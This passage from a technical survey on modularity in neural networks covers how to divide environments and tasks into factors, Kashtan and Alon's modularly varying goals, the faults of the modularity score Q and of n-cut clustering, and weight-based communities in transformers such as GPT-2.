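This criterion can separate factors that the independence criterion would join. If we measured many such buildings after two weeks, the two rooms in each would have almost the same temperature, so we could closely predict one reading from the other. Yet the rooms barely influence each other over any single hour.

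For an environment in which an agent acts, the standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the next state depends on chance but only through the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward. In a factored Markov decision process the state is a list of variables, and the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* under action *a* is a product of small terms:

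$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i P\big(s'_i \mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\, a\big)$$

where pa(*i*) is the set of variables that directly affect variable *i*. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) relies on the fact that this set is often small. With ten binary variables, a full table for one action contains more than a million probabilities to specify. If each variable depends on only two others, 40 are enough. Groups of variables that affect one another, but not the variables in other groups, are natural candidates for modules.

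Variables that evolve separately can still form a single problem for the agent. The value function guides the agent's choices by giving the total reward it can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that factored transitions don't in general give the value function a matching structure. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) adds that this remains true even if the reward is also factored, because the value eventually depends on every variable that influences a reward, even indirectly.

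In a small example, an agent controls two lamps, *x* and *y*, each off (0) or on (1). Switching one lamp never affects the other, so the dynamics split completely into one part per lamp. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the value *V*(*x*, *y*) were a sum of one part per lamp, then *V*(0,0) + *V*(1,1) would equal *V*(0,1) + *V*(1,0).

| Reward at each step | Lamps the agent may switch in one step | *V*(0,0) + *V*(1,1) | *V*(0,1) + *V*(1,0) |
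|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each lit lamp | Both | 38 | 38 |
| One point for each lit lamp | Only one | 37.1 | 38 |
| One point if the lamps match | Both, or only one | 20 | 18 |

The task splits into one problem per lamp only when the agent is rewarded for each lamp separately and can switch both at once. If it can switch only one at a time, it has to choose between them. If the reward is for matching, the agent needs only one bit, whether the lamps differ, and the state of either lamp alone is useless. In the same environment, a network that predicts the lamps could reasonably have a module for each, but there is no reason to expect this of a network that chooses actions for the matching reward.

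Trained agents sometimes develop modules that match divisions in the environment's dynamics. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks that learned navigation tasks formed separate modules for the two axes of movement as a penalty on their connections increased. In one of the three tasks, some networks also disconnected one of the actions, and performance collapsed when the penalty passed a certain strength. So the modules matched a real division in the environment, but only when the penalty was in the right range.

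### Subgoals that recur

A subtask can also count as a module because it recurs. An animal that moves between habitats may need different food and a different way to keep warm, but it always needs to eat and keep warm. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon based an experiment on this idea in 2005, using modularly varying goals, a series of goals that combine the same subgoals in different ways.

They first evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, which give 0 only if both inputs are 1. One goal was

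$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

where XOR is the parity of two bits. The other goal, *G*<sub>2</sub>, had OR in place of AND. Some populations evolved towards *G*<sub>1</sub> throughout, while for others the goal switched between *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> every 20 generations. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, summarise the results. The fixed goal typically produced compact circuits without modules, including one with 10 gates. Switching produced modular circuits that were slightly larger, including one with 11 gates. That circuit had a module for each XOR and a third that combined their answers, and only a few connections in it had to change when the goal did.

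In the second experiment, Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks on the retina task. With a fixed goal, the networks had no clear modules. When the goal alternated between "an object on both sides" and "an object on at least one side", the researchers reported one module for each side and a small final part that changed with the goal.

To compare networks of different sizes, they used a normalised version of the modularity score Q:

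$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

*Q*<sub>rand</sub> is the average score of randomly rewired networks, and *Q*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score. A value of 0 therefore means the network is no more modular than random wiring, and 1 means it is as modular as possible. In the linear networks of the 2009 paper, modular wiring typically scored above 0.2 and non-modular wiring around 0.

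Evolution also reached a perfect solution sooner when the goals varied, and the advantage was larger for harder goals. The goals had to share subgoals, though, since switching between random goals that shared none usually produced neither modules nor faster evolution.

Kashtan and colleagues built the 2009 model to explain these results. In it a network is just a table of weights, the matrix *A*, which turns an input *v* into an output *Av*. Its fitness falls with its distance from the desired output *u* and with the size of its weights:

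$$F(A) = -\lVert Av - u\rVert^2 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2$$

where ε is small. In the simplest case, goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output depends on two weights, *a*<sub>11</sub> and *a*<sub>12</sub>. Goal 1 requires *a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub> = 1, and the cheapest way to achieve this is to make both weights ½, which mixes the inputs. Goal 2 requires *a*<sub>11</sub> − *a*<sub>12</sub> = 1, and the cheapest solution is ½ and −½, which also mixes them. Only one pair of weights satisfies both equations, *a*<sub>11</sub> = 1 and *a*<sub>12</sub> = 0. The first output then uses only the first input, and by the same reasoning the second output uses only the second.

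The model also explains the speed. Under a fixed goal, *A* quickly reaches the line of weights that meet the goal, then moves slowly along it towards the lowest-penalty point, in a time proportional to 1/ε. When the goal switches, the same stretch of line becomes a steep slope, so *A* moves rapidly to the point where the lines for the two goals cross. If the goals stop changing, the weights drift back along the line and the modules slowly disappear.

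In this model, however, a wider set of examples could do everything that variation over time does. The two inputs are always equal under goal 1 and always opposite under goal 2, so they are uncorrelated across both goals. A single fixed goal that included both examples would have the same modular solution. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that a linear system can meet both goals at once, while a circuit whose goal switches from AND to OR cannot. They also show that the evolved modules follow the correlations between inputs and outputs across the goals. The linear model therefore explains modularity largely by the independence of the inputs, and only partly explains the circuits, where the goals conflict.

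### Objections and later tests

Some biological evidence supports the hypothesis. Kashtan and colleagues cite a study in which bacteria from constant habitats, such as parasites that live inside cells, had less modular metabolic networks than bacteria from changing habitats, such as soil. But comparisons like this can't rule out other causes, and *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews several theories of how modules arise.

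A more basic difficulty is deciding which changes of goal are modular. In the 2009 model, a linear goal is modular if each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. For the circuits and the retina, people recognised the shared subgoals by looking at the formulas. A project that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp published a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, collected in *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022). The opening post, *Introduction*, proposes a general definition, in which a change from one goal to another is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that have the same weights everywhere except in a single module.

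The definition doesn't require that training find these networks, so it avoids inferring the task's modules from the trained network. But a commenter pointed out that almost anything satisfies it. If a tenth of a large network's weights is enough for any of the goals, we can put the whole solution in that tenth and leave the other weights idle. Every change of goal then affects only one module. Discarding the idle weights first might fix the definition, but "idle" would need a definition that doesn't create a new loophole.

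The project also tried to repeat the 2005 retina experiment and mostly failed. Its evolved networks had no clear modules under fixed or alternating goals, whatever the mutation rate, population size or selection method. The replication wasn't exact, since it used a simpler rule for choosing parents and left out the logic circuits, but an effect that is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology shouldn't depend on such details.

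*Introduction* offers two explanations. The search may have failed to find the modular solutions, or repeating the same switch may favour networks that handle that switch with very few changes, and these need not be modular. For example, a network without modules could be tuned to flip from AND to OR but cope badly with any other change. If the second explanation is right, the goals should come from a large set with the same subgoals, and no goal should appear twice. Clune and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the modular networks they evolved with a connection cost adapted faster to a single, unfamiliar switch of goal.

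One reader of the project tried randomly varying the task for networks trained by gradient descent. The networks saw two handwritten digits side by side. Some were trained only to output the sum *x* + *y*. Others were trained to output *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* were whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 passes through the data, and then trained on the plain sum for a final stretch. The reader then changed one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed relative to its size. In a network with a separate part for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same. The average change was about 0.68 for networks trained only on the plain sum and 0.55 for those trained on the varying task.

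That is a drop of about a fifth, in the predicted direction. But it is based on about four successful runs of each kind, and some networks with varying goals failed to learn at all. The measure is also ambiguous, because it would fall if the units merely had more constant activity that no digit affected. The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure.

Chen and Murata, in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, used gradient descent on a harder problem. They trained a network on small colour photographs, alternating its goal between detecting aeroplanes and ships. Afterwards it regained 96.5% accuracy on aeroplanes within a few passes through the training images, while a network trained only on ships took longer. But the ship network had never learned to detect aeroplanes, so its slowness isn't evidence of forgetting. Chen and Murata inferred that their alternating networks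 were modular because two densely connected four-unit patterns were common after pruning. Such patterns may occur inside modules, but counting them doesn't show where the modules are or what they do. The two goals also shared no clean subgoals, only general visual features such as edges and curves.

Recurrence is still a reasonable way to define the parts of an environment, because it identifies the parts that are useful to keep when the goal changes. But the evidence that learners adopt those parts as modules is much weaker than the 2005 results suggested.

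### One environment, four divisions

The four criteria can divide the same environment in four different ways. For example, an agent might visit many rooms, each with a lamp, a motor and a gate. The lamp is red or green and the motor is on or off, with each state equally common, and neither changes during a visit. In 90% of rooms, the lamp is red if the motor is on and green if it is off. The gate starts open in half the rooms, regardless of the lamp and the motor. If the motor is on, it switches the gate between open and shut at every step.

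The agent's goal alternates between signaling when the motor is on *and* exactly one of two signs (a red lamp or an open gate) is present, and signaling when the motor is on *or* exactly one of those signs is present.

| Criterion | Division | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Lamp and motor / gate | The lamp and the motor share 0.53 bits, and at any given moment the gate shares none with them |
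| Range | Lamp / motor / gate | All eight combinations occur |
| Interaction over time | Lamp / motor and gate | The motor moves the gate, and nothing else affects anything |
| Recurrence across goals | Lamp and gate / motor | Both goals use the same comparison of lamp and gate |

The appropriate division depends on the network's task. The range criterion suits a network that has to report all three factors using little energy. Interaction over time is more relevant for a network that predicts where the gate will be next, and recurrence is more relevant for one that has to keep up with the alternating goals. Three factors can be divided in only five ways, and each of these criteria supports a different division. A researcher who picked the criterion after looking inside the network could therefore claim a match for any network that didn't put all three factors in one module.

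## What do graph scores and weight clustering measure?

To compare a network with its task, we have to divide the network as well as the task or environment. The quickest way to divide the network is to look only at its weights and ignore what it does. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as links, and apply methods from the study of social networks and image processing. These methods group the units and score how well separated the groups are. We need the grouping to compare the network with the task, but many of the results below concern only the score.

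### How Q works

For a network with *L* links, the modularity score of a grouping is

$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where *l<sub>s</sub>* is the number of links inside module *s* and *d<sub>s</sub>* is the number of link ends attached to its units. Every link has two ends, so there are 2*L* ends in all. If we cut each link in the middle and rejoined the ends at random, a link would have both ends in module *s* with a probability of about (*d<sub>s</sub>*/2*L*)². The second term is therefore the share of links we would expect inside the module by chance, given how many links each unit has.

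Suppose that a network has two modules of *n* units each. Every unit connects to all the units in its own module, and a fraction *p* of the possible links between the modules exist. Béna and Goodman built their networks this way. Links have a direction, so there are *n*² links inside each module and *pn*² running each way between them, for a total of 2*n*²(1 + *p*). The share inside modules is 1/(1 + *p*). Each module has half of all the link ends, so the share expected by chance is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Subtracting gives

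$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac12 = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

Q is 0 when *p* = 1 and the two modules are really one. It rises to 0.17 at *p* = 0.5, 0.41 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.49 at *p* = 0.01, and can't exceed 0.5. For *g* equal modules the maximum is 1 − 1/*g*, or 0.9 for ten modules. A Q of 0.45 is close to the maximum for two modules but only half the maximum for ten.

The formula also shows that Q hardly changes once few links remain between the modules. With 25 units per module, 625 links are possible in each direction. Cutting the number from six each way to one raises Q only from 0.490 to 0.498. But six links can carry much more information than one, and Béna and Goodman's digit task needs only one bit to cross between modules. Most of the differences in connectivity that matter for a division of labour fall within a narrow range at the top of Q's scale, where they also found that specialisation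 rises sharply.

Nobody knows a trained network's modules in advance, so a program has to search for the grouping with the highest Q. No known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time, so programs use approximate methods. The popular Louvain method moves one node at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

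### Faults of Q

The grouping with the highest Q can hide small modules, because whether merging two modules raises Q depends on how large the rest of the network is. Merging modules *i* and *j* raises Q when they share more than *d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*/2*L* links, the number expected by chance. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of 30 groups of five fully connected nodes, with single links joining the groups in a ring. The network has 330 links and each group has 22 link ends, so chance predicts 22²/660 = 0.73 links between any two groups. Neighbouring groups share one link, so merging them in pairs gives a higher Q (0.888) than keeping all 30 groups apart (0.876). If the ring had only 20 groups, chance would predict 1.1 links and merging would lower Q.

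Maximizing modularity can merge groups joined by single links when each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. In a network with 40,000 connections that threshold is 141, so a subtask that takes only a handful of units could easily be merged into a larger module. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) point out in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that if the same total weight between groups is spread evenly over weak links to every other group, merging never raises modularity, however large the network is. Dense networks may therefore be less prone to this problem than heavily pruned ones. One can also check for merged groups by clustering each module again by itself to see whether it splits.

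Networks with no structure can score high. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. If we put the nodes into seven groups at random, each group will have about 8 internal links. But there are so many groupings that one of them typically has about 36 internal links per group. That grouping puts 63% of the roughly 400 links inside groups, compared with the 14% expected by chance, so its Q is about 0.49. Two dense modules with 1% of the possible links between them have the same score.

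Sparser graphs can score higher still. According to *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021), large random graphs in which every node has three links almost always score above 2/3, while an early set of real networks ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a common rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates real modules, but warn that the number means little without a comparison to random graphs. The random graphs have to be of the right kind, because the typical score differs among the models covered in *Modularity and random graphs* (2025). For a layered neural network, a random graph that allows links within a layer would be a poor baseline.

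The third problem is that many different groupings of the same network can have almost the same Q. This is more serious for correspondence, because it affects the grouping even when the score is reliable. In a network of *k* equal modules, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², or 0.005 for 20 modules. Even if the 20 modules are joined in a chain, there are 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 ways to merge neighbours or leave them apart, and many of these have almost the same Q. Good and colleagues found that, in three metabolic networks, high-scoring groupings of the same network disagreed about which nodes the largest modules contained. Two runs of a program could therefore report the same Q for a neural network when only one of the groupings matched the task. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats such problems as reasons to interpret Q cautiously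 rather than abandon it. That is reasonable if researchers repeat the search and report how closely the groupings agree.

### Cutting a network at its weak links

Filan and colleagues used a different score, which accounts for the strength of connections. They set each link's strength to the absolute value of its weight and ignored the link's direction and the units' thresholds. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they treated each channel (all the units that share a filter) as one node.

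The normalised cut of a division into clusters *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>k</sub>* is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where *W* is the total strength of the links that leave a cluster and vol is the total strength of all the link ends attached to its units. Without the division by vol, the cheapest cut would often be to snip off a single weakly connected unit. With it, a unit on its own adds 1 to the sum, the most any cluster can add, because all of its links lead elsewhere.

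Suppose that we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its link ends, with stronger links more likely to come up. The probability that the link leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by *k*. This is roughly the share of connection weight that crosses cluster boundaries. If all the clusters have the same volume, then

$$Q = 1 - \frac1k - \frac{\text{n-cut}}{k},$$

so for a fixed number of equal clusters the two scores carry the same information. They differ when clusters are unequal, since n-cut gives a small cluster the same influence as a large one. The analyst also has to choose *k* for n-cut, whereas a search for the highest Q determines the number of modules as well.

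Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is again too hard to do exactly. The standard approximation is spectral clustering, which von Luxburg (2007) explains in detail in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Filan and colleagues used a version with five steps.

1. Put the strengths of all links in a matrix *A*, and put each unit's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix *D*.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, *D*<sup>−1</sup>(*D* − *A*).
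3. Find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each unit, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
4. Use the *k* numbers that each unit has received as its coordinates in a space of *k* dimensions.
5. Group the resulting points by *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

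The method works because of an identity. If *f* assigns a number to every unit, then

$$f^{\top}(D-A)f = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2,$$

which is small when strongly linked units have similar numbers. Assignments of this kind have the smallest eigenvalues. If a network consists of *k* disconnected parts, exactly *k* eigenvalues are zero, and all the units of a part land on the same point. Weak links between the parts move the points slightly.

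For example, four units *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* might form a chain with links of strength 10, 1 and 10. Finding two clusters requires two eigenvectors. One gives all four units the same number, and the other gives them 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1. The points for *a* and *b* lie close together, far from those for *c* and *d*, so the method cuts the weak link in the middle. Each cluster has a volume of 21 and the cut link has a strength of 1, so the n-cut is 1/21 + 1/21, or about 0.10.

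The n-cut can still be misleading when small groups of units separate from the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues occasionally found scores near zero in networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, apparently for this reason. They retrained those networks until the score was clearly above zero. This avoids a meaningless result, but it means the published scores for that kind of training come from a selected set of networks.

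### The same function with different clusters

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times larger. If we then divide its outgoing weights by 10, the rest of the network receives the same values as before, so the network's output stays the same for every possible input.

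Rescaling a unit this way can move it to another cluster even though it does the same job. Suppose that *b* and *c* in the chain are ReLU units, and that we rescale *c* so that the link from *b* to *c* has a strength of 10 and the link from *c* to *d* has a strength of 1. The best division changes from *a* and *b* against *c* and *d* to *a*, *b* and *c* against *d* alone, and the n-cut rises from 0.10 to 1.02.

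Training a network to have a low n-cut could lower the score just by rescaling the weights. To prevent this in their experiment, Filan and colleagues adjusted every hidden unit after each training step so that its incoming weights and threshold had a fixed overall size. Their definition of the score for ordinary networks, however, uses the raw weights. Units in the same layer usually start training at a similar scale, so the distortion is probably milder in these networks than in the chain. Normalising every network before clustering it would still be sensible.

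Even with the scale settled, more than one graph is reasonable, because units can be similar in the information they receive or in the outputs they affect. Lange et al. compared several clustering methods of both kinds in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*. Methods based on inputs usually agreed with each other, as did methods based on outputs, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. This matters for tasks such as parity or the retina, where one could look for modules that share pixels or for modules that share an effect on the answer. A researcher who reports a match with the task should specify which kind of module was compared.

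### Shuffled copies

An n-cut can be low regardless of what the network has learned. If a layer has a few strong weights and many weak ones, some division will avoid cutting the strong ones. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguished absolute clusterability, which is how low a network's n-cut is, from relative clusterability. Relative clusterability is how low the n-cut is compared with those of copies of the network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer. They clustered 50 shuffled copies of each network. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 has a p-value just under 0.02.

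Pruning, which removes the weakest connections, shows why both measures are useful. In networks that had failed to learn anything from random data, removing 90% of the connections lowered the average n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks averaged 9.33, so the networks had become more clusterable in absolute terms simply because they were sparser.

The shuffled copies are an imperfect baseline, however. They keep the set of weights in each layer but not the total strength of each unit's connections, and they don't perform a task. Some networks trained with a penalty on absolute weights had an n-cut of 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. Shuffling probably scatters the few strong weights into isolated fragments, whereas in a working network they have to form paths from input to output. A trained network can therefore have a higher n-cut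 than its shuffled copies even if training didn't suppress modules.

Filan and colleagues also compared pruned networks with a stricter baseline, copies in which they shuffled only the remaining weights and kept the pattern of connections. The trained networks had lower n-cuts than these copies, and the copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled networks. Both the pattern of connections and the values of the weights therefore contributed to the clusters.

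### How clusterable are ordinary networks?

In their main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They then divided each network into 12 clusters. The table gives the n-cut divided by 12 for MNIST, averaged over five networks for each kind of training. If a network were divided at random into 12 equal clusters, about 92% of the weight would cross boundaries.

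| Training | Weight crossing boundaries | Same, in shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| With dropout | 83% | 86% | 5 of 5 |
| Pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| With dropout, then pruned | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights, then pruned | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Random groups strengthened before training, then pruned | 48% | 77% | 5 of 5 |

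For ordinary networks the difference is consistent but tiny, about one percentage point. The shuffled copies' scores vary so little that every network scored better than its copies without having clear clusters. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), likewise calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, had a larger effect. It made networks more clustered, although one might expect it to spread connections widely and blur any clusters. Lange et al. also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other penalties on weights had more modest effects.

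The random groups in the last row of the table had nothing to do with digits, yet strengthening them lowered the share of crossing weight to 48%, a much larger effect than pruning or dropout had, with no loss of accuracy. A low n-cut is therefore poor evidence that the task shaped the clusters.

The findings also depended on the type of network and the number of clusters. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST without penalties were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies before pruning, and less clusterable after it. Six large networks for classifying photographs were all more clusterable than their shuffled copies, though some only slightly. In Inception-V3, which was designed with parallel branches, only 24% of the weight crossed cluster boundaries, but the figure was almost the same in the shuffled copies. When Filan and colleagues divided each of 40 pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST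 networks into two clusters instead of 12, none was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

### Do the clusters follow the task?

Filan and colleagues tested whether the task influences clusterability by using pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, the images came from random classes, and the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. In the other, both images belonged to the same class, and the network only had to name it. They predicted clearer clusters in the first version, because a separate part of the network could process each image without information from the other.

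The count of distinct columns supports the idea that this task is separable. The only information needed from the left half of the image is which of ten classes it shows, or 3.3 bits. When both halves show the same class, a network can ignore one half or combine the evidence from both, so it benefits less from processing them separately. The results for pruned networks appear below with those of three other experiments.

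| Task | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, different classes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Two digits, same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Two garments, different classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |
| Two garments, same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| 512 polynomials | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Random labels, memorised | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
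| Random labels, not learned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |

The separable task produced the lower n-cut with digits, as predicted, but the higher one with clothing. Relative clusterability matched the prediction in both cases, though for clothing the gap between trained and shuffled networks was only slightly larger in the separable task (0.41 against 0.35). The pruned networks were right for 72% of the test images with different garments and 95% of those with matching garments, so a difference in task difficulty could account for some of the differences in either direction.

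Even a clear result would have supported only a weak claim. The experiment compared the scores of divisions into 12 clusters, but the task suggests two parts and a final step. A low score also doesn't show whether any cluster received most of its input from one image. The graph includes the pixels, so checking how the clustering grouped them would test correspondence directly, at least on the input side. Ellefsen and colleagues did much the same for the retina task.

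A similar experiment with convolutional networks put the two images in separate colour channels. Networks were somewhat more clusterable when the images came from different classes, but after pruning, no network was more clusterable than every one of its shuffled copies.

The polynomial task gave a stronger result. The network received two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to compute 512 polynomials at once, one for each sum that can be formed from the nine terms 1, *x*, *y*, *xy*, *x*², and so on up to *x*²*y*². Each non-constant term appears in 256 of the polynomials, so it would make sense to compute it once and reuse it. After pruning, about 67% of the weight crossed cluster boundaries, compared with 78% in the shuffled copies. We would expect this if the network had a module for each term, but the score doesn't measure what the clusters compute, and a task with 512 related outputs might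 produce clusters for other reasons.

Filan and colleagues also mixed two datasets, MNIST and a set of images in which the network had to count vertical lines. The mixture gave an n-cut of 7.96, or 8.26 when the two kinds of image also had separate sets of labels. Both values are between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. If separate regions of the network handled the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either dataset alone, because two unconnected regions would need only six clusters each and fewer clusters cut less weight. In pruned MNIST networks, 50% of the weight crosses boundaries with four clusters and 74% with 12.

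This is evidence against the simple view that each type of input gets its own region. It doesn't rule out specialised parts, because both kinds of image used the same pixels and the network could have reused edge detectors for both. The line images were also highly artificial. Here, too, nobody compared the clusters with the two kinds of image.

The random-label experiment is the clearest evidence that a network can be clusterable when its task has no modules. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images made of random pixels with random labels, so there was no digit, half or shared subgoal to find. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, even with 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20. Their n-cuts before pruning were no lower than at the start of training, and their n-cuts after pruning matched those of their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, all ten networks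 trained without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. The gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.41, larger than the 0.30 for real digits.

Clusters therefore seem to develop as a network learns, and not merely because gradient descent changes its weights. But learning arbitrary answers is enough to produce them. Although each memorised image could be called a small part of the task, no definition based on independent factors or recurring subgoals would pick out larger groups of random images. A network trained on a task with real parts might contain the same kind of clusters, so being more clustered than its shuffled versions doesn't by itself show that it has found those parts.

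### Training for clusters

If ordinary networks have faint clusters, one can try to sharpen them by training for clusterability. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which are low when a graph is easy to divide. In small networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, 46% of the weight crossed cluster boundaries with the penalty and pruning together, compared with 59% with pruning alone. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffled copies averaged 8.14, so much of the improvement may have come from making the weights more uneven.

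In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) found that pretrained models were hard to divide into clusters, and trained new ones with a loss that penalised connections between clusters. For a task with ten kinds of photograph, they reported that the clusters contained different and smaller circuits, meaning sub-networks that are enough to recognise one kind. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Their clustered models also formed smaller circuits, but were no more specialised by task than ordinary models.

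Smaller circuits are useful because they give an analyst less to inspect, whether or not each cluster matches a subtask. For judging whether clusters do match subtasks, the more important part of the later finding is the absence of any extra specialisation. That absence is easy to understand, since a penalty on links between clusters contains no information about the parts of the task.

The kind of noise added to a network can determine whether its clusters match a known structure. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that had to learn four independent functions of their inputs. The researchers added noise to the units' activity and grouped the units in each layer by how similar their incoming weights were. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian indicated four clusters when the noise grew with a unit's activity,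 but not when the noise had the same size at every level of activity. The task was the same in both cases, so its structure alone was not enough to produce matching wiring. Comparing the number of clusters with the number of functions is more informative than a single score, although a full comparison has to check which inputs each cluster receives.

A study can also measure clustering and correspondence separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports Q for recurrent networks with two groups of units, with one value for their connections and another for their activity. It also introduces measures of how strongly each group favours one of the two outputs and how differently the groups respond to the items the network must remember. Q could be high while these measures were low, for instance if both groups fed both outputs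 equally.

### Communities in transformers

Large language models are transformers, and their structure makes it harder to draw a graph. Their main components include attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The heads have few direct connections of the ordinary kind. Each one reads from and writes to the residual stream, a list of numbers that all layers share. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore inferred the links by checking whether one component writes in the directions that another reads. If *W* is the matrix by which the earlier component writes and *R* the matrix by which the later one reads, the coupling between them is

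$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of both matrices means that multiplying either by a constant leaves *C* unchanged, which avoids the rescaling problem. *C* also stays the same if one recodes a head's internal activity by a rotation. For directions chosen at random, *C*² averages 1/*d*, where *d* is the length of the list, so each pair of components has an exact chance level.

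Wang applied this to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 144 heads. Each pair of heads in different layers can interact in three ways, which makes 28,512 possible links. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the distance between the layers. The Louvain method divided the resulting graph into five communities. None resembled a single layer, since each spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

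The grouping was stable over ten runs with different random starts. In every run, one community contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help it copy sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. Switching off that community of 30 heads removed nearly all of the model's copying ability. Wang used only the weights to find the communities, so weight clustering can sometimes pick out a group with a real function.

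*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) builds its graph from activity instead. The researchers linked the stream's units by how closely their activity correlated over 1,000 samples of text, and found between 6 and 87 communities per layer. The communities changed gradually from one layer to the next. They depend on the texts as well as the model, so they are closer to the model's behaviour than weight clusters are. However, units can also be active together because the topics they respond to tend to occur together.

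Clusters of either kind are best treated as candidates for functional modules. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up to Filan and colleagues' work, therefore separately measures how clearly a network divides into clusters and whether those clusters perform subtasks. Wang tested only the community that held the induction heads, because its function was known in advance, and did not determine what the other four do.

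## How can one test what a module does?

Researchers mostly use three methods to test whether a cluster of units is a functional module. Ablation switches a part off, which shows whether the network needs it for a task. Probing trains a small classifier on a part's activity, which shows whether the part holds a given piece of information. A weight mask deletes everything except a chosen part, which shows whether that part is enough for a task.

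A part can pass one test and fail another. In the imaginary retina network where two groups of hidden units each work out the complete answer, either group holds the answer and is enough to produce it. But the network doesn't need either one, because the other can replace it. The network does need its output unit for every image, though that unit can't produce the answer alone.

### Switching a part off

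In an ablation experiment, the researcher measures a trained network's accuracy on each subtask, then holds the activity of one part at a fixed value, usually 0, and measures the accuracies again. Repeating this with random groups of units of the same size is also important, because removing many units at once harms most networks, whichever units they are.

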